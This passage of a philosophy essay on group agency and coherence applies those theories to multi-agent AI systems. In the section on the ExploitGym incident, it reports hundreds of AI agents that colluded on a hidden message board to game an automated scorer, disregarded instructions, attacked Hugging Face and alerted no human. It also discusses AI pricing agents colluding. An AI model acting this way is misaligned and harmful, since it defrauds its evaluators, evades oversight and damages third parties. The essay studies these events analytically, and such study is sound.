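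Gilbert's account fits the husband and wife who agreed to treat rain as 40% likely. He was tempted to sell a ticket more cheaply because he expected the sale to benefit them both, so their common interest gave him no reason to keep to the agreement. A joint commitment does, because he owes it to her not to depart from the agreed number on his own. Common interest is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient on Gilbert's account. But the directors could jointly commit themselves to each of their three policies in turn. Her account explains why the resulting clash belongs to the board as a body, but not how the board should resolve it.

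Michael Bratman's account of shared intention attributes intentions only to individuals. As Pettit summarizes it, two people share an intention to do something when each intends that they do it, each intends this because both have that intention, and all this is common knowledge between them. Bratman's fuller account also requires them to make their more detailed plans mesh. The couple in the shop both intended that they have dinner together, but their plans didn't mesh because she was planning a picnic and he was planning a roast.

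Bratman can explain what went wrong without treating the couple as a third agent. A person who intends an end shouldn't make plans that will frustrate it. Each spouse intends that they eat together, so each has their own reason to make the two plans fit. They must share this aim, but their other interests can differ, since he may want to avoid paying for a restaurant while she wants the conversation. A common interest isn't enough, because Paul and the billionaire Sheldon want the same party to win but may not intend to do anything together.

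Pettit objects that people can meet conditions like Gilbert's and Bratman's while following a convention that the group's view is whatever the majority says today, as the firm's directors did. This is a good objection if we want to know which groups have stable minds of their own, but it matters less for the couple, who need to agree about only one dinner.

Michael Bacharach, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden look instead at how members reason about what to do. Suppose two people who can't communicate must each choose High or Low. They get $10 each if both choose High, $5 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. If each asks "What should I do?", the answer is to match the other's choice, so two Lows are an equilibrium even though High seems obviously right. People who use *team reasoning* ask "What should we do?" They find the best combination of choices, two Highs, and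 each do their part. The hat players could also use team reasoning to reject the plan of always volunteering, although none of them could improve on it alone.

The two people in this game have a perfect common interest, but that isn't enough to make them a team. They must also think as members of one. The theorists differ about what prompts people to think this way. Bacharach emphasized that people may come to identify with a group when they see how much their results depend on one another, while Sugden emphasizes each member's assurance that the others will reason in the same way.

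A team needs a ranking of outcomes, but its members could adopt one for the occasion. Edward and Othniel, for instance, could send small crews if each asked what would be best for the two of them. The firm's directors, by contrast, may all ask what the firm should do, but they disagree about the answer, and team reasoning doesn't tell them how to combine their opinions.

### Norms before agents

On all these accounts, we first identify what unites a group and then ask how the group should think or act. Easwaran and Stern argue instead that norms of belief come from the purpose of credences, which is to guide action or represent the world, and don't depend on a prior fact about who the agent is. On this view, it "isn't the job of a credence function to represent your one true self". Sets of credences ought to fit together when they serve one shared goal and people can adjust them to one another.

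This gives a more sensible verdict on the careless firm. The directors want it to prosper and they sit in the same room, so they can be criticized for their clashing policies whether or not they have ever cared about consistency. We can reach this verdict without first deciding whether the firm is an agent, though it does depend on the directors having a common goal for the firm.

If coherence norms come from the function of credences, even one person at one moment is not guaranteed to be unified. Easwaran and Stern borrow an example from David Lewis, who believed that his town's main street ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used one belief to get around town and another to reach distant cities, so the contradiction did no harm. They suggest that rational norms may not apply here, although they allow in a footnote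 that this may go too far and that a weaker requirement may apply.

The weaker requirement seems right. David would be in trouble as soon as he had to walk along the main street to find the railway, and a person can't easily tell in advance which beliefs she will need to use together. Similarly, a firm's separate budgets for its factories and its offices can rest on different forecasts for years, until somebody has to choose between a new factory and a new office.

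### Unity in degrees

For Easwaran and Stern, the pressure on a group to cohere has no sharp boundary. Its strength depends on the group's *degree of unity*, their term for how much the members share and how easily they can coordinate. The two live on different continents and wrote their paper together, and they suggest that the demand for coherence between them was greater when they could talk than when they couldn't reach each other. Unity can also be limited to a subject, so scientists working out the structure of a molecule don't need to agree about religion.

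How irrational a group is depends on both its degree of unity and its degree of incoherence, which measures how far apart its members' credences are. Two directors who meet every day and use slightly different forecasts may deserve more criticism than two distant allies whose forecasts differ greatly. Easwaran and Stern offer no formula for combining the two measures.

Rovane also allows for borderline cases. She writes that the grounds for treating a group as an agent are less clear the further its actual practice is from joint deliberation. But on her account a badly divided group is less of an agent, whereas on theirs, if its members share a goal and could easily talk, it may be an agent that is doing badly.

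### A person whose values have changed

Suppose Saul pays a man to inform on the Christians in Damascus before setting out to persecute them. After his conversion on the road, he pays another man to hide them. The payments cancel each other out, so Saul has wasted the money he spent on both. If two departments of a firm had done this, the owners would want an explanation.

Easwaran and Stern don't think Saul must have done anything irrational. A person's earlier and later selves usually ought to cohere, because they see their life as one project, and memory and intention help them coordinate. But the later Saul may reasonably regard the earlier one as a competitor. Even so, both selves may care about the state of the road and how much money is in his purse, so he still has a reason to keep his beliefs on those subjects in line with his old ones. If he had changed his mind gradually, the pressure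 to keep his other beliefs in line would have weakened gradually too.

They also mention a lawyer who has to argue at different times that different people committed the same murder. This case is less comfortable because both trials were supposed to find out who did it, even if the lawyer had a different task in each.

Brian Hedden argues that norms of rationality apply to a person only at a single moment, and that personal identity plays no part in them. On his view, the later Saul should treat his earlier opinions much as he would treat a stranger's, as possible evidence. If each payment made sense given what Saul believed and wanted when he made it, there is nothing to criticize. Like Easwaran and Stern, Hedden compares a person's time slices to different people. They conclude that time slices and groups of people can both be under pressure to cohere, while he denies that a person's time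 slices are required to cohere with one another.

Hedden can still explain why most people's beliefs are fairly stable. Each time slice ought to believe what its evidence supports, and tomorrow's evidence will include most of today's. By the same reasoning, two strangers with the same evidence ought to agree, whether or not they share any goal. This reasoning assumes that the evidence supports only one answer. In response to a similar suggestion, Easwaran and Stern say that people can only grope towards such an answer, so they can't rely on it to coordinate.

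Christine Korsgaard starts from the need to act. A person has one body and can't do two incompatible things with it, so she has to settle the conflicts among her motives and choose as one agent. Because most of what she does takes time, she also has to think of herself as the person who will finish it. Korsgaard compares this with a state, which exists only if the people living in a territory have made themselves into one agent. On this view, the student who has promised to be in two places can't leave her two points of view separate. Rovane could reply that this gives the student a reason to unify them but doesn't show that she has.

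Korsgaard's argument gives Saul a reason to deal with what he started, since the informer is still at work in the city where he now has to live, but it doesn't require him to keep his old aims. Something similar applies to a firm, which has one bank account and can't spend the same money twice. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) applies a moderate version of Korsgaard's and David Velleman's ideas to groups, without their more ambitious philosophical claims.

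The other accounts fit Saul less well. For Rovane, he may have become a new agent if he no longer takes his old convictions into account when he deliberates. Under Pettit's test, he could abandon his old policies as long as he doesn't make a habit of it. Bratman thinks plans hold a person's life together over time, but a person may reconsider a plan when his reasons change as much as Saul's did. Gilbert's walkers can release each other from their commitment, but the later Saul can't ask the earlier one for release. If Saul tried to reason as a team with his earlier self, they would have no shared ranking to reason from.

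### One member, several groups

A person can also be required to cohere with several groups that aren't required to cohere with each other. Easwaran and Stern imagine Angela, who is a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of a political party. Her laboratory, church and party disagree about various things, but they share few interests and mostly can't coordinate, so there may be nothing wrong with their disagreement. Angela, however, belongs to all three, and to a fourth group made up of her earlier and later selves.

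Suppose that on one day she visits the church, the laboratory and the party in turn, and that the other members' credences in some proposition are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. She learns nothing during the day. As a rough measure of incoherence, we can add up the squared gaps between her credence and each group's, and between each of her credences and her next. (The figures and the measure are invented.)

| Angela's credences during the day | Gaps with the groups | Gaps with herself | Total |
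|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

She does as badly by never changing her mind as by agreeing with everyone she meets. Wavering a little halves the total, but the best amount of wavering depends on how much each plurality counts. If her consistency with herself counted double, her best credences would be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Easwaran and Stern don't know what should set these weights. They mention how much time she spends with each group, how much she cares about it and how much power it has over her. They also take no position on whether a single standard could combine the demands of all four pluralities.

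A politician who tells each audience what it wants to hear could use this as an excuse. Easwaran and Stern reply that he still errs by his own standards if he cares about the combined result of his actions. They are more sympathetic to a Miami politician who approves a community centre by the ocean, which makes sense only if the coast will be safe for decades, and also campaigns for flood insurance on the grounds that the sea is rising. Both projects need the support of people who disagree about the climate, and both may do good whether or not the sea rises. If asked, he should say that he is only supposing each project's premise.

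Angela would face weaker demands if her party were the kind of group List and Pettit describe, with views distinct from those of its members. She could help it reach a consistent policy at noon and disagree with that policy at home. Rovane would say that the thinking she does for the party isn't hers. On either account, her private credence can stay at 0.5 all day. The conflict returns when she has to act alone for the party on a matter it has never discussed, because she then has no official view to follow and has to rely on a credence of her own.

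## When does a system of several AI agents count as one agent?

The people in a firm or a political party exist before they join it. A business that uses AI can create the members of a group for a single task, decide in advance what each of them will know, and switch them off an hour later. Whether such a group meets the conditions that philosophers set for groups of people then depends on how the business designs it.

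An AI agent is usually a language model (a program trained to produce text) that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a trading account. The text it responds to, called its *context*, includes its instructions, notes and the results of earlier steps. In an *orchestrated system*, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among several sub-agents and combines their results.

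Suppose a wholesaler asks such a system to prepare for the winter on a fixed budget. In a typical design, the orchestrator reads the request and writes separate instructions for each sub-agent. A sub-agent starts with an almost empty context, so it sees its own instructions and whatever it looks up, but not the other sub-agents' work. When it finishes, it sends back a short result but not everything it read. The orchestrator can reject the result or stop the sub-agent, and the wholesaler can overrule them all. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this design in which the company's most capable models can decide to launch a few sub-agents, delegate work to them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool.

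The sub-agents share an aim only to the extent that their instructions convey it. One may be told to secure supplies and another to raise cash, and each may treat its own order as the whole job. Information mostly flows through the orchestrator, so two sub-agents can hold facts that together imply something no agent in the system knows, like the two doctors who never compared results. Coordination is usually easy because the orchestrator can read both reports before anyone acts, but it loses that advantage if it lets the sub-agents spend money without asking.

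### Thirty lost from one budget

Suppose a system of several AI agents counts as one agent, and its sub-agents can trade a contract that pays 100 if winter demand is high. One sub-agent has read about strong orders and has a credence of 0.75 in high demand, so it buys the contract for 70. Another has read about full warehouses and has a credence of 0.35, so it sells the same contract for 40. Each expects to make 5.

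| Winter demand | Purchase | Sale | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +30 | −60 | −30 |
| Not high | −70 | +40 | −30 |

If the orchestrator had approved both trades on the same information, it would have made Ben's mistake, because one agent would have treated both prices as good. In the case described, no single agent did, and the accounts of group rationality differ on that case.

| Account | Who or what is at fault? |
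|---|---|
| Gillies | Not the two sub-agents, because they shared a budget but had no way to communicate |
| Easwaran and Stern | The system as a whole, if the orchestrator could easily have compared the trades |
| Pettit | The system, if it normally keeps its decisions consistent; otherwise it is no agent at all |
| Rovane | No single agent, because nobody weighed the two trades together |
| Gilbert | Nobody, unless the sub-agents had jointly committed themselves to a price |
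| Bratman | The sub-agents' plans failed to mesh, but this matters only if they intended to do the job together |
| Team reasoning | Neither sub-agent, if it didn't know that it had a teammate |
| Hedden | Nobody, if each credence fitted the evidence that the sub-agent had |

Easwaran and Stern's verdict is the most useful to the wholesaler because it identifies which part of the system needs fixing. The orchestrator could prevent the loss without any messages by setting a single price of 55 and forbidding anyone to buy above it or sell below it, but this would ignore what the sub-agents had learned. A shared record of trades would be better. The second sub-agent would see that another sub-agent had just paid 70, which is some evidence that demand will be high, and could ask why before selling.

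However, the accounts alone can't prove that anything went wrong. Suppose the system bought the contract on Monday, a bad forecast arrived on Tuesday, and the system then sold. It has lost 30 for certain, but a careful human trader would have done the same. To criticize the system, the wholesaler has to know what information was available at each trade.

### Copies of one model

The two sub-agents may well be copies of one model, with the same *weights* (the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds to a given context). Sharing weights doesn't make them one agent, because copies with different contexts can believe different things, as these two did. They resemble Ada and Baz, who started with the same prior and saw different coins.

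Copies with the same weights don't necessarily share an aim either. If each copy wants its own run to succeed, the same words describe their desires, but different outcomes satisfy them, as when two runners both want to win a race. If each copy wants as many runs as possible to succeed, they share an aim.

Whether a copy cares about the common result or only about its own run matters when helping other copies lowers its own chance of success. Suppose a copy can give up a 30% chance of completing its own task to raise the chances of 20 other copies by 5 percentage points each. Helping adds 1 expected completed task among the other copies and loses 0.3 of its own, so the copy should help if it cares about the common result, but not if it cares only about its own run. If it values another copy's success at w times its own, it should help when w is above 0.3. Copies with the same weights have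 the same w in the same context, but w could still be zero.

### Rivals, and rivals that collude

Now suppose the buyer and the seller work for competing wholesalers. A dealer sells the contract to one for 70, buys it from the other for 40, and keeps 30. The pair has lost as much as before, but nobody owns both accounts, so the two agents are like the strangers in Lisbon and Osaka, even if both firms use the same model. Nau and McCardle test rivals for riskless profits like the dealer's, but the two firms, like Ada and Cleo, could trade with each other instead. At a price of 55, each would be 15 better off.

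Two rivals can also come to share one aim while their other aims still conflict. Suppose two rival firms each have an AI agent that sets their prices, and they earn the invented profits below.

| | Second firm charges a high price | Second firm charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| First firm charges a high price | 15, 15 | 4, 20 |
| First firm charges a low price | 20, 4 | 10, 10 |

Each firm's profit has a part that both firms share and a part that one gains at the other's expense. If u₁ and u₂ are the profits, then

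u₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2,

and the formula for u₂ is the same except that the second term changes sign. When both charge high prices, the shared part is 15 and the contested part is 0. If the first firm undercuts the second, the shared part falls to 12, but the first firm's contested part rises to 8. Undercutting is therefore a mistake for the pair and a good move for the firm that does it.

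If the pricing agents begin to collude, they have a common interest in setting prices, and they will do better if they use the same forecast of how much customers will pay. But they do not need to agree about which of them will win a contract they are both bidding for, so at most they count as one agent when setting prices. Nobody else should want them to be coherent even about prices, because customers pay less when the two agents' plans clash.

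### Is the whole system an agent?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List applies to AI the theory of group agents he developed with Pettit. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on those preferences in light of its representations. Its "hardware" can be biological, electronic or social. He suggests that a firm is a special case of artificial intelligence, which runs on people and procedures instead of chips. An orchestrated system combines the two, since its members are software organized much like a firm.

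List argues on explanatory grounds that some groups really are agents. If we can't make sense of a firm's behaviour without attributing aims to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent; when workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, the agents are still the individuals. Disagreement among members doesn't count against a group being an agent, as long as we still need to treat the group as one to explain what it does overall.

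By this test, the two trades count slightly against treating the wholesaler's system as one agent. The system lost 30 and ended up with no contract. The sub-agents' separate credences easily explain why it bought at 70 and sold at 40 on the same day, but no single credence does. Over a whole winter, though, the system might restock whenever supplies run low, using dozens of sub-agents that each last an hour. That pattern would be explained by the system's own aim and not by the aim of any sub-agent.

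A sceptic could reply that the orchestrator's aim explains the pattern just as well, as a manager's aims explain what her assistants fetch. This is convincing if the same orchestrator runs all winter, but much less so if the system regularly replaces it and each new orchestrator continues from the records, because the aim then outlasts every agent that pursues it.

List is mainly concerned with responsibility. People may be responsible for what an AI system does because they operated, authorized or designed it, but he argues that their combined responsibility can fall short of what a human would bear for doing the same thing. He would therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or somebody has arranged to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too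 demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability plausibly fills the responsibility gap only if there is an independent justification for holding the group responsible.

Many real systems will include both people and AI agents. At the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether such a group can be blameworthy.

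### Ten agents guessing a number

List's test relies on judgement about which explanations we need. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead looks for statistical signs that a group of models is more than a collection of individuals. In his main experiment, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and aren't told how many of them there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

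The agents have to propose different numbers to succeed. If the target is 53 and all ten always propose the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten, never 53. In preliminary tests with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents with each of three sets of instructions. The first set only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as an occupation, a personality and values. The third gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the other agents might do.

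One of his tests asks whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do. It uses the score

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is member k's guess compared with an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score is a sign of *synergy*, which is information that the members provide only jointly. A light that is on when exactly one of two switches is up is a simple example. The position of one switch tells you nothing about the light, but the positions of both tell you everything.

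| Instructions | Synergy by this score | Do three members' guesses together predict the group's later error? | Groups whose members behave in distinct ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | Yes | No | Fewest |
| Persona | Yes | No | More |
| Persona and thinking about others | Yes, with the weakest evidence | Yes | Most |

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a mere aggregate of agents into an integrated group. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many groups, which gave a highly significant result. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the first test at the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce. Even in the third condition, a third member's guess added almost no information beyond that from the most informative pair. Riedl suggests that the agents were each adjusting to the same feedback rather than forming more complex ties with one another.

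The instructions also didn't make a significant difference to how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several members each provide separately) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs members who share a goal but contribute different things to it.

He repeated the experiment with four other models. Three succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, usually kept overshooting in one direction and then the other. Qwen3 was one of the three that did well, but its agents sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning, trying to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

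The experiment didn't test whether a group does better than one agent working alone, and it used only one task. Riedl also warns that synergy can arise in very simple systems and isn't evidence of sophisticated thought. Synergy isn't evidence of coherence either, because two sub-agents that always traded against each other would be closely coupled but would lose money every time.

### Seven hundred agents and a message board

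In July 2026, a far larger group formed without anyone designing it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software, and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), by researchers at the AI risk organizations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found an improvised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

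The agents had different tasks but a similar problem. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. A general method would have helped all of them, so they shared an interest in finding one, even if none cared about another's score. They attacked Hugging Face mostly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

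Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the apparent motives, sometimes several per agent, of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, but if the figures are roughly right, most of these agents could have joined to help with their own tasks.

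Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Many of these volunteers believed they had little to lose, which weakens the evidence that they valued a common result. They had already seen the answer to their task illegitimately and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the earlier calculation, any value of w above zero is enough to justify the risk if an agent has no chance of its own to give up.

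Agent 49903 probably had more to lose. It had invented a way for agents to send the board information about the scorer after their own runs ended, and others tried it. But 49903 removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the likely benefit too small to justify the risk to its own task. So it seems to have given its own success considerable weight.

However, agents usually shared their discoveries even when it didn't clearly benefit their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding. Either a shared aim or a habit would explain this sharing. OpenAI believes the models learned to cooperate while training with its official collaboration tool and then cooperated elsewhere without being asked.

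About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' agents worked together, so cooperation didn't require shared weights. Some agents accused others of ignoring their instructions or overwriting their work. Given the proportions, many of these disputes were probably between copies of the same model, which suggests that shared weights didn't prevent conflict. Copies with the same task sometimes formed teams. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which thought of the founder as its "predecessor" and chose a different name for itself.

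That newcomer came closest to being the board's orchestrator. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But it could not enforce anything, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents instead developed rules that named owners for shared work and let agents call for a hold or veto an action. In one case, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Its teammate D was worried about breaking the rule, so it looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later thanked it. This is close to the discipline Pettit requires of a group agent, since an earlier decision constrained a later one. In another case, an agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal,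 waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

Every agent on the board also had instructions from OpenAI to solve its task only by the intended method. Like Angela, each agent therefore belonged to more than one group, and the groups' demands conflicted. More than 90% of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one continued on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another, which was helping with the attack, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Some agents reported problems to the board as if it were the proper authority, but no agent alerted a human.

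The board's most important shared belief was that the scorer would read the records of the agents' work and fail anyone who had cheated. This was false. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out soon after the board began. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. They satisfied Consensus on this point, but their agreement meant that the error wasted more of their time.

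It is harder to say whether the 1,200 agents made up one larger agent. The teams that had owners and kept to their rules come closest to meeting Pettit's and List's conditions. The board as a whole looks more like List's cooperating villagers, because we can explain most of what happened by supposing that each agent read the latest news and went where the prospects seemed best. The investigators relied heavily on AI models to analyse the records, and they warn that these may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. For Easwaran and Stern, the answer matters less, because agents that shared an aim and could message one another had reason to make their plans fit together. Overwriting a colleague's work during a hold was therefore a failure by the group's own standards.

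Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. By then, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and the attack soon faded. The board had no procedure for replacing them, as a firm normally would for its directors. But its messages remained, and agents that later found them adopted some of the same conventions.

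## How can one tell whether agents share a purpose that nobody can state?

The agents on the message board wrote down many of their reasons, but the investigators still couldn't be sure how much each cared about a common result. Outsiders often have less evidence than that. A firm's directors may disagree about what the firm is for, and a language model's aims, if it has any, come from training and may not appear in any document. We need to know what a group was trying to do before we can say whether its loss is a failure.

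The wholesaler's AI system bought a winter contract for 70 and sold the same contract for 40. Suppose she can see only the two trades and the missing 30. At least three explanations fit:

- *Clashing credences.* The system is one agent that wants to protect the budget, but it acted on a credence of 0.75 in high demand when it bought and 0.35 when it sold.
- *Different aims.* The two sub-agents are separate agents, and both have a credence of 0.55. The buyer overpaid because it wants to secure supplies, and the seller accepted too little because it wants to raise cash.
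- *A misdescribed aim.* The system is one agent that learned in training to value completed trades. It completed two, and it didn't mind paying 30 for them.

The system would be incoherent only if the sub-agents' credences conflicted. If their aims differ, each sub-agent did well by its own standard, though the wholesaler may regret how she instructed them. If she misdescribed the aim, the system succeeded at something she did not want.

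### Reading a purpose off behaviour

Suppose the wholesaler goes through the year's records, sees that the system usually bought cheaply and sold at a profit, and concludes that it aims to make money. The two winter trades would then be mistakes, but they are also evidence about the aim. Counting them makes "make money" fit the records slightly less well and "complete trades" slightly better. She can't leave them out as mistakes without assuming the aim she is trying to discover.

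She can partly avoid this circularity by inferring the aim from some of the trades and using it to predict the rest. But if the prediction fails, the fault could be in the system or in her description of it.

A utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour, so finding one is no evidence of a purpose. If the system values the exact sequence of things it did that year at 1 and every other history at 0, then it maximized its utility perfectly. The same defence works for the academic who paid $60 to get back the offer he started with, since he may have wanted to make three swaps. The wholesaler therefore has to limit what a purpose can be about, perhaps to money and stock, and she can't determine from the records which limit is right.

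### Counting the rankings behind a set of choices

Once we have fixed the options, we can ask how many preference rankings it takes to explain a set of choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who picks one option from every possible menu. If each pick is the menu's highest option in a single ranking, the choices are rational in the usual economic sense. If no single ranking fits, they look for the smallest set of rankings such that every pick is the best on its menu according to at least one of them.

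One of their examples is a diner who picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes explains both choices, but two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may be sensible, because a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably cooks steak well.

Two people with different tastes can produce the same pattern. Suppose Nina and Omar watch Nina's favourite film unless Omar would rate it below 4 out of 10, in which case they watch his favourite.

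| Film | Nina's rating | Omar's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 9 | 2 |
| Comedy | 7 | 6 |
| Western | 5 | 8 |

The couple see the comedy if the cinema is showing only that and the western, but they switch to the western if it adds the horror film. Kalai and colleagues describe the same rule for one person, who does the most moral thing available unless it would require too great a sacrifice. Explaining these choices takes two rankings, whether a couple, a person with a conscience or a diner makes them.

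A small change in the rule makes the couple look like one person. Suppose they watch Nina's favourite if she rates it above 6, and Omar's favourite if she doesn't. Every choice now fits a single ranking, which lists the films Nina rates above 6 in her order, followed by the rest in his. So coherent choices don't show that only one set of tastes is behind them.

Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options. They take an option, b, that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other options, they write a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option on top explains the choice. If the person chooses b, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option on top makes b the best of what is left.

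They also prove that, as the number of options N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need N − 1 rankings. With three options, 6 of the 24 possible patterns fit one ranking. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 do. So fitting one ranking across many menus is evidence of order, unlike fitting a utility function over whole histories.

But the number of rankings needed to explain a set of choices is a poor guide to the number of agents or aims behind them. If a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, explaining the guest's choices among 100 slices would take seven rankings. If a voter always picks the middle candidate on a scale from left to right, explaining the voter's choices among 100 candidates would take more than 40. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter may be balancing two opposed considerations every time. By the same reasoning, a committee of two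 factions that always compromise could look like dozens of factions taking turns.

### What couples buy

Economists have better evidence about households, because prices change for reasons unrelated to any one household. Without knowing what either partner wants, economists can therefore test whether a couple acts on a single utility function.

Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and the household gets just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. It may buy less tea and more coffee. If it maximizes one utility function, the effect of a small rise in the price of tea on its purchases of coffee must equal the effect of the same rise in the price of coffee on its purchases of tea. In symbols,

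Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂m, and Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ,

where xᵢ is the amount of good i, pⱼ is the price of good j and m is the household's total spending. The condition is called *symmetry*.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what happens if the household is two people with different tastes. They assumed only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that neither partner could be made better off without making the other worse off. Such a couple acts as if it maximized

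μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂,

where μ measures how much say the first partner has. The sum looks like Harsanyi's, but μ can change with prices and incomes. Suppose the husband drives a taxi and loses some of his say at home when petrol becomes more expensive. A rise in the price of petrol then reduces the couple's spending on his beer by more than symmetry allows, because a rise in the price of beer has no matching effect on anyone's say.

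For the couple, the formula becomes

Sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + vᵢwⱼ,

where σ is symmetric, vᵢ is the effect of a rise in μ on purchases of good i, and wⱼ is the effect of a compensated rise in price j on μ. Prices can upset symmetry only by changing μ, and any change in μ alters the purchases in the same proportions. This leaves a recognizable pattern, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one. Three people with a say would have two independent weights between them, so the departure could have rank two. In principle, an economist can therefore estimate the least number of people whose wishes count without learning what any of them wishes for. The test needs detailed data, since a household's spending must cover at least five goods before it can break the two-person condition.

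Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they didn't reject the two-person condition for couples. The single people act as a control, because if symmetry had been rejected for them too, the problem might have been the data or the theory of demand. The evidence for efficiency is weaker, because the two-person condition is easier to satisfy and the tests may have missed some violations.

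### Who receives the money

A second test needs less mathematics. If a couple has one utility function, what it buys should depend on its total income, not on which partner receives the money. Economists call this *income pooling*.

A wife who earns more than her husband may differ from other wives in many other ways. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, therefore studied a late-1970s policy change in the United Kingdom that transferred a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives. Using a national survey of family spending, they found strong evidence that couples then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

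Other things, such as clothing prices or tastes, may have changed at the same time. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, reports that when Hotchkiss reanalysed the same data in 2005 with childless families as a comparison group, the relative change in spending on women's and men's clothing was no longer statistically significant.

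Fisher studied a later reform. Until 2003, low-income British couples with children usually received a tax credit with the main earner's wages. In late 2002, the average award was about £81 a week, while the main earner made about £201. In 2003, the government split the credit and paid the part for children to whichever parent was their main carer, while barely changing the total. Fisher compared these couples with middle-income couples, whom the reform affected less.

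The low-income couples spent more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. Some of the largest effects were on things the whole family shares, with more spending on the home and less on holidays. Fisher found no effect on broad categories of spending, so he would have missed these effects if he had looked only at those totals.

These results count against income pooling, but the new payment's name could also explain them. It was called the Child Tax Credit, and parents may spend more on children when money arrives under that name. A single agent who keeps mental accounts could do the same.

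Income pooling does not prove that a household has one purpose, either. Suppose two flatmates pay for heating separately, and each adds money until the flat is warm enough for them. She pays £30 and he pays £20. If £10 of his income moves to her, she can pay £40 and he £10, which leaves the flat just as warm and each of them with the same money for everything else. Their spending would pass the income-pooling test even if they agreed about nothing but the heating. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a group has several purposes than passing it is that the group has one.

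### Aims that come from training

Researchers can change a language model's circumstances more freely than economists can change a couple's. They need to, because training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. If every completed trade in the wholesaler's training data made money, a system that learned to value profit and one that learned to value completed trades would have looked identical until winter.

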